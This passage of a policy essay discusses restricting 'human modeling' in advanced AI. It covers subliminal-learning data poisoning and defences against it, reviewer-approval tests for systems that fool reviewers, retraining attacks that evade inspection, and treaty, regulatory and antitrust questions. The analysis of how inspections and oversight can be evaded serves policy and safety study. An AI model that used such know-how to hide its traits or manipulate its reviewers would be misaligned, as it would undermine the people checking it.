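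The same commenter raised a more serious problem for inspectors. Human modeling varies in amount and in how explicit it is. If useful systems need some of it, pressure to reduce the total may leave them with less overall, but most of it in implicit forms that are hard to understand. Strict inspection could then make the remaining human models harder to find.

Experiments on *subliminal learning* show that inspectors can't always tell what a model will learn from data by reading it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" language model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming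 the cat as its favourite animal, although its training data never mention cats.

The effect can be strong. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 9% to 50% in one setting. But the share was only 13% when the training included opening instructions and the test didn't. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes those, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same limits apply.

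Subliminal learning is a limited threat to a system without human models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the teacher and student must start from the same trained base model, and a science system trained from scratch shares no base model with a chatbot. The danger is greater if a developer tries to turn a general language model into a science-only one, or secretly keeps a version of its system that models humans and uses it to produce seemingly harmless training data. Even then, the experiments mostly transfer simple preferences, such as a liking for wolves, which are much simpler than a working model of human psychology. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that similar traits tend to transfer together, so a teacher may pass on more than the trait its developer intended.

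Inspectors have some defences. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, the transfer depends on the few places in the data where teachers with different traits would write different numbers, and hiding those places from the student mostly prevents it. That paper also identifies the new trait from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes other methods for finding the tainted part of an otherwise harmless dataset. The simplest precaution is to bar a restrained developer from training on anything a human-modeling system has produced. That would exclude many of the best formal proofs, which such systems now write.

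### How much human modeling to allow

A workable rule can't ban every human model. One commenter in 2019 gave the example of a police data scientist who builds a simple statistical program to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The program models human behaviour, but nobody would worry that it will use its predictions to get away with a crime. A sensible limit would depend on whether the remaining human models could help a system deceive the people checking it.

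An inspector could try to measure directly how often reviewers approve a system's bad designs. In the transit example, a good human model raised the share of bad designs that the team approved from 10% to 80%. The inspector could collect designs that measurements had shown to be bad, some from the system under inspection and some from a simple optimisation program that clearly doesn't model people. Reviewers would then approve or reject them without knowing the source. If they approved 10% of the simple program's bad designs and 15% of the system's, the probability that an approved design in the transit example is good would fall from 0.90 to 0.86, a drop small enough that a rule might allow it.

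Such a trial would need about 700 bad designs from each source to reliably distinguish 10% from 15%. It works only where someone can measure quality without asking for opinions, and it would miss a system that could fool reviewers but didn't try to during the trial. Still, unlike a count of forbidden documents, it tests for the harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

The limit also has to allow for false alarms. If an inspector runs 1,000 probes and each has a 1% chance of reacting to a harmless pattern, a system with no human models will set off about ten. The inspector could run the same probes on a reference system trained only on permitted data, and investigate only if the developer's system sets off clearly more.

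The strict form of the restriction is much easier to check than the looser one. An inspector can compare a dataset of proofs and simulations with a short list of permitted sources. The looser form also permits technical writing, and every textbook contains some information about its author and readers, so the inspector has to decide how much of that information to allow.

### After the inspection

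A developer could pass every test and then add human models the next day by retraining the system. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, a retraining attack with 300 million tokens took about 17 hours on two chips. For a system trained on 10 trillion tokens, 300 million more would be 0.003% of the total. A larger system would need more chips, but far fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues' methods are designed to monitor. By their figures, 33 high-end AI chips have as much computing power as 100 gaming graphics cards, so monitoring such small numbers of chips would mean tracking consumer electronics.

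It isn't clear how much human text would give an advanced science system a useful model of people. The filtered biology models resisted this amount of retraining, but their subject was narrow and takes expert material to teach. Common human behaviour may be easier to learn, especially for a system that already reasons well.

A developer might not need to retrain the system to give it knowledge of people. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about the biology left out of their training data. A science system that reads English could likewise use a psychology textbook or a reviewer's old emails. A system that accepts only formal problems couldn't read these, but its developer could still connect it to a chatbot that translates for it.

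*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a chain of zero-knowledge proofs, one for each update to a model, showing that the current weights came from the inspected ones through training on approved data. This would reveal an unauthorised change to the official copy but not the existence of a second copy. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could prevent secret copies by keeping the weights encrypted and logging every use, but the secure hardware for this still needs a lot of development. Whistleblowers can already help, but they are a much better safeguard against a secret project with hundreds of staff than against two engineers who retrain a copy over a weekend.

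## What an agreement to restrict human modeling would need

The parties to a joint restriction on human modeling would have to agree in writing on what it forbids, which systems it covers, who joins, who inspects, what happens to violators and outsiders, and when it ends. Nobody seems to have drafted such an agreement, but draft treaties to halt or cap AI development in general deal with most of the same points.

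An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades.

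### The IASEAI draft

The draft prohibits training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is below what some well-known 2025 models took to train, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about $4 \times 10^{24}$) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about $5 \times 10^{24}$). People could keep using the AI systems they already have.

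To enforce this, the members would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A small hidden group of chips could therefore break the monitoring rule quickly but would take much longer to break the prohibition.

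The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips today would take less than one chip in three years, and the chip rules would be useless. They dislike restricting research but see no way around it. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and members could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

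### Data, abilities or uses

A restriction on human modeling could apply to training data, abilities or uses. A strict data rule lists the permitted sources, so a developer can tell before training whether it complies. But the rule forbids a lot of harmless material and doesn't cover what people show the finished system.

A rule about what a system is able to do would target the danger more directly. It might forbid any advanced system if reviewers miss flaws in its bad designs more often than in those of a simple program. But a developer would learn whether it had broken the rule only after paying for the training, and two governments could dispute the test result for years.

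A use rule is the easiest to accept because it removes a few products without restricting the underlying technology. It also does the least to achieve the restriction's purpose, since a general language model used only for physics would comply.

Because many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them except for permitted purposes, and then only in types and quantities that fit those purposes. An agreement could treat human data the same way. A party that wanted to train a system on engineering textbooks would have to declare its purpose and the number of textbooks. This rule would handle new kinds of data better than a fixed list would, but it would give the parties more to argue about.

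A limit on computing is much easier to define than a limit on human modeling, because everyone can agree on what an operation is, but it is less closely tied to danger. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds low because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities.

A ban on human models isn't a milder version of a halt, because the two forbid different things:

| System | IASEAI draft | Strict ban on human models |
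|---|---|---|
| Chatbot already in use | Allowed | Forbidden, unless the ban covers only new systems |
| Self-driving car that predicts what pedestrians will do | Allowed | Forbidden |
| New chatbot with 8 billion parameters | Allowed with approval | Forbidden |
| New, very large system for proofs and proteins | Forbidden | Allowed |

The draft expressly makes room for self-driving cars, as an example of AI built for one application. The small chatbot falls between its two thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens come to

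$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{13} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, about half the upper limit. A model of that size can already be very persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed.

### Which systems to cover

Nobody needs a treaty about spam filters, so a ban on human models needs a lower limit on capability. The simplest way to set one is to borrow the draft's upper threshold but allow larger runs on certain conditions:

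> A party may train an AI system with more than $10^{24}$ operations only on data from the permitted list, and only with rewards that a computer calculates without human judgements. Nobody may retrain such a system on other data, however small the run.

Below the threshold, companies could go on building human-modeling systems. Above it, they could build only science systems.

The second sentence deals with retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to put forbidden biology back into a filtered model, their longest attack used roughly $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations by the same rule of thumb, about 1/800 of the draft's lower threshold. Training a science system with a trillion parameters on the same 300 million tokens would take about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$, also below the threshold. A general halt can ignore runs this small because they don't create much new capability, but an agreement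 on human models can't, because one such run might be enough to turn a permitted system into a forbidden one.

Scher and colleagues would probably reject this clause, since it permits the large training runs they want to stop. Their former colleague Bensinger argued that the ability to do science is what makes advanced AI dangerous. The clause would also make a halt harder to enforce. Under the draft, any run above the upper limit is a violation, but with an exemption for science, inspectors would have to find out what each large run was learning.

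A government might still find the clause easier to accept than a halt. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A restriction on human models would let work on medicines, materials and aircraft continue, which might appeal to defence ministries but would give others little reason to feel safer.

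The ban would appeal less to AI companies, because they couldn't use larger training runs for their next general assistants. Extending it to existing chatbots, which even the IASEAI draft does not do, would remove the products that bring in much of their revenue.

### Members and inspectors

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States might gain only about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimated that an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Both estimates are about AI in general. An agreement could delay only human modeling more advanced than what chatbots can already do, since developers in several countries already have that capability.

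Either kind of agreement therefore needs the United States, China and all their large developers to take part. The draft gives these two governments the first seats on an executive council, which can add other members. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow because of the two powers' influence, helped by offers of security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctions if those offers fail.

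The draft supports each government's own efforts to check the other, rather than asking both to trust a neutral agency. It gives inspectors physical access to chips, at least until someone develops reliable monitoring hardware. The inspectors' first task is to tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. To enforce a ban on human models, they would also have to examine the data, the reward program and probably the weights. The United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors read its companies' training data. That is a lot more to ask than access to a building, and the results would be less certain.

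Restricting research would be harder too. The draft covers research on better algorithms for general AI, while a ban on human models would have to cover work on simulating people, predicting users and learning from approval. Far more people can do that work, since adapting a small open chat model to predict customers' replies doesn't take a frontier researcher. The subject also overlaps with psychology, advertising and much of alignment research. A narrower rule could forbid adding human models to systems above the threshold and allow the rest of the research.

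### Violations and withdrawal

The draft's penalties start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these fail, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a dangerous project. This threat makes most sense when the violation is obvious, such as when a secret data centre is carrying out a prohibited run.

Violations of a ban on human models would often be less serious than running a secret facility, and some would be accidental, because a system can form an implicit human model without its developer intending it. A workable agreement would therefore need graded responses. A developer that used an unlisted dataset might have to retrain without it. One that hid a dataset could lose its permission for large training runs, and the members could treat a secret facility as seriously as the IASEAI draft does.

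A bigger problem is how quickly a country could move after breaking the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in place makes a fast move possible, but a country that breaks a halt still has to train a more advanced system, which takes many chips and usually months. A country that breaks a ban on human models may need only a weekend of retraining if it already has a powerful science system. Twelve months' notice of withdrawal would then give the other parties little protection unless the system's weights stayed on chips that both sides monitored until the notice ran out.

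### Binding those who don't join

A coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell them to countries that stay out, or sell them only to buyers who accept inspection. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may similarly trade the chemicals on its most restrictive list only with one another, and since 2000 the same has been true of a second list.

The United States already uses chips as leverage against China. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own, and guessed that China was many years behind. If both countries joined the agreement, outsiders would have almost nowhere to buy large numbers of advanced chips. If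 China stayed out, chip controls would slow it down for a while and give it another reason to make its own.

A coalition can also use access to its customers as leverage. Suppose an outside company could earn $3 billion a year from science-only AI inside the coalition. Outside the coalition, it could earn either $6 billion a year from human-modeling AI or $2 billion from science-only AI. If the coalition bans only the sale of human-modeling products, the company will make both kinds and earn $9 billion. If the coalition shuts out any company that builds human-modeling systems anywhere, the company can earn $6 billion by staying out or $5 billion by selling science-only AI in both markets, so it will stay out. With these invented figures, the stronger rule works only if the coalition's market is worth more than $4 billion a year to the company. The rule wouldn't work on an army or an intelligence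 service, which don't have customers to lose.

A coalition would also struggle to keep out goods designed with a forbidden system. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. They also considered banning those countries' products that were made with the chemicals but didn't contain them, and decided that this wasn't feasible. A medicine designed by a human-modeling system would be just as hard to distinguish from other medicines.

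Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken both kinds of leverage. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both open-weight, and OpenAI says gpt-oss-120B can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. No coalition could recall the downloaded copies, and an outsider could keep using them and adapting them to new purposes on far fewer than 16 chips.

The coalition's members could still stop publishing the weights of new human-modeling systems, which would leave outsiders without many chips further behind. They would also have to keep the weights of their best science systems private, because anyone who downloaded them could try to add human models cheaply. A restrained developer that wanted to share its work would do better to publish its proofs and designs than its weights.

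### When it would end

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their halt only when alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place. They also want a globally monitored project to build the AI. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power.

A ban on human models is mainly meant to protect people's ability to check AI, so it could have a narrower condition for ending. It could end when inspectors can reliably tell honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. But researchers can't learn to do this without studying systems that reason about people. The agreement would have to let them study such systems under supervision, and they could study systems below the threshold freely. A halt has a similar problem, but researchers could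 still study existing chatbots.

Neither agreement could start all at once. The draft has a staged plan that begins with transparency and confidence-building, because Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't ready for the rest. A restriction on human models could have stages too:

1. Companies describe their training data in a common format, and governments exchange the results of persuasion tests.
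2. Governments agree on uses they will not allow, such as covert persuasion of one another's officials.
3. Developers keep human data out of very large systems for a few kinds of work, such as chip design.
4. The rule extends to every system above the threshold, with inspections.

The first two stages could begin without new inspection technology. The last stage would need inspection methods that don't yet work well enough, and a government could reasonably refuse to agree to it until they do.

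### Existing limits in Europe and China

Some governments have already restricted AI that deals with people. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has forbidden using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act also applies to companies elsewhere that sell such systems in the EU, so it is an example of using access to a market to bind outsiders.

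According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, but not the analysis of written text. An employer can therefore look for signs of frustration in workers' emails without breaking the ban, though privacy law may still prohibit this. The ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' emotions from their voices, but not its customers'.

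Emotion recognition in other settings generally counts as high-risk AI. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

China's rules cover chatbots that behave like people. They were adopted on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Five government departments issued them jointly, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins says a company must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

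Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, describe China's December 2025 draft rules as aimed at addiction and other psychological harms to users. The draft applied mainly to services for the public in mainland China and excluded companies' internal systems and products for users abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* Under a rule with that scope, a company could use a system with detailed human models in its own laboratory, or sell a companion app in another country.

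The Chinese draft also called for providers of companion services to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene in serious cases. A chatbot can't do that without a human model. The EU, by contrast, stops employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces. Both approaches make sense as consumer or worker protection, but neither limits what an AI system learns about people.

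There is some evidence that rules of this kind are spreading. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, calls China the latest of several jurisdictions to act on harm from companions and chatbots. New York and California had passed laws on AI companions before China published its draft. This suggests that the jurisdictions acted more out of a shared worry about vulnerable users than because of pressure from one country's market. There is little evidence of evasion so far. The clearest gaps are activities the rules still allow, such as analysing text in Europe.

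Legislators seem willing to act when a harm has identifiable victims, such as a teenager who depends on a chatbot or an employee who is constantly monitored. It is harder to campaign on behalf of a laboratory's reviewers, who may be approving bad designs without knowing it.

### The White House accord

The closest thing to joint restraint among American developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general.) The signatories lead Nvidia, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the accord calls for developers to have internal controls that track dangerous abilities, a team to manage those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee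 the work.

The accord is voluntary and one page long. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

In December the companies agreed to form their teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

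None of this restricts human modeling. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That standard concerns what a model does, so a company could meet it with a system that understands people extremely well. But once the auditors have regular access to a company, a government could ask them to check the company's training data too, without having to create a new body.

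### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

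In antitrust law, public speeches are weak evidence of an agreement. A signed promise to leave out an ability that customers want would be much stronger evidence, and a safety rationale might not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. White House support might not excuse the promise either. In 1940 the court held that informal approval by officials did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices.

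An agreement on human models is more exposed to this problem than the accord is, because a joint ban would take away much of what customers pay for, while hiring an auditor takes nothing from them. A company can decide on its own to build only science systems, and several companies can lobby together for a law that requires it. But without a waiver or a statute, a private agreement among the leading developers would be legally risky. A company could also be sued over a conditional promise that named its rivals, since the promise invites them to do the same.

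### The United States and China

Any agreement would need the United States and China, which have started talking about AI, though not about limits on what developers may build. At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

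When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). They did agree on one limit. Bessent told CNBC that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He said competition between the two countries would not affect this.

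This is another limit on uses, and it would be hard for either side to check. It also has the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant illustrated with their transit designs. If an AI has a good model of what an officer will approve, the officer may approve its plans whether or not they are good. A government could follow the exact wording of the promise and still have an AI making most of the decisions.

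The two governments could raise this in a modest way through the new dialogue. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Those could include methods for testing how often experienced officers approve a bad plan from a military planning system. The two sides could compare these methods without revealing the plans or the training data, and neither would have to give up a system. If the tests showed that officers were easy to fool, each government would have a reason to want less human modeling in its own military AI, whatever the other decided.
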